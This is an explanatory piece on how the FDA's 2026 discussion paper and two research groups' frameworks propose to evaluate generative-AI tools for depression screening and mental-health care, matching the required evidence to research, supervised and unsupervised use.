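In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026). The paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). In it, the FDA asks the public 26 questions. Under the approach being considered, developers would test a device's competence outside the clinic, confirm it clinically, and monitor it afterwards in proportion to the risk (AuntMinnie, *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*).

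The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, supports assessing a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). A screening tool that suggests an interview to a doctor would rank fairly low for independence. An app that tells someone at home that they aren't depressed would rank high for both independence and potential harm.

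The paper also raises the possibility of companies filing information about a general-purpose model with the FDA. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that whoever sells the device would still have to show that it is safe and effective. The existence of a file on the underlying model would therefore not be evidence that a depression screen works.

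*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, care providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments. There is little precedent to follow because, as MedTech Dive reported in September, no device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way. Britain and the European Union have their own medical device laws, which developers who want to sell there must check separately.

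### How much evidence before which use

The full sequence is slow. Recruiting 1,960 patients at a clinic that sees 50 new ones a week takes nine months even if everyone agrees to take part, and the trial comes after that. By then, the company that supplies the underlying model may have replaced it several times.

Flathers, Dwyer, Rozenblit and Torous, psychiatric researchers at Harvard, argue that mental-health services need practical checks on AI tools now, because millions of people already use them. They cite a "Psychologist" character on Character.ai, which has had over 205 million conversations. They add that any evaluation may be out of date once the model changes, and that traditional certification is often too slow to keep up.

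Flathers and colleagues divide their checks into three layers. The technical layer covers matters such as privacy, data storage and cost. For example, a team can ask the tool whether it stores conversations and compare the answer with the company's published policy. The knowledge layer tests clinical facts and safety, for instance with statements about suicide. The reasoning layer examines how the tool reaches decisions. Clinical teams can start these checks immediately, and Flathers and colleagues suggest reassessing each tool every quarter.

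Arnaout and colleagues propose stricter requirements as a tool's intended role and potential for harm grow. They distinguish three layers of maturity. Exploratory work tests accuracy and agreement with human annotators, usually on existing data, and supports no clinical claims. Validation adds expert judgement and studies with users, often on new or external data. Deployment requires evidence on workflow, long-term effects, fairness and safety, with continued monitoring. Of the 60 papers they sampled, 68% were exploratory, 32% had reached validation, and none had reached deployment.

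Neither group sorts its demands by research, supervised and unsupervised use, but their arguments imply roughly this:

| Use | Flathers and colleagues | Arnaout and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Research, with no effect on care | Privacy and data checks before patients' material goes in | Technical accuracy on existing data, with modest claims |
| Supervised by a clinician | All three layers, repeated quarterly and after major updates | Convergent and discriminant validity, plus studies with experts and users |
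| Unsupervised | The same checks, with the hardest testing on crises and the limits of the tool's role | All of the above, plus evidence of safety, fairness and benefit in real use |

The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they address different situations. When people are already confiding in a chatbot, waiting three years for a trial does not protect them, and an afternoon of testing may show that the chatbot mishandles suicidal messages. Waiting does less harm when a clinic is deciding whether to introduce a screening tool, because its patients already get some form of assessment and a bad tool could leave them worse off.

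Quick checks are much better at showing that a tool is unfit for use than that it is fit. A tool that recommends the wrong drug has failed, but one that answers every exam question correctly may still miss depression in a patient who talks only about back pain. Flathers and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that high exam scores do not predict performance in open-ended clinical situations.

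Supervision justifies requiring less evidence for a tool only if the supervisor can catch its mistakes. A doctor who interviews every patient can overrule the tool's score. But a doctor who reads only the AI's transcript can't know what relevant questions it failed to ask, and a doctor who sees only flagged patients can't catch the cases it missed. A tool used for assessment in either of these ways needs nearly the same evidence as one that works alone.
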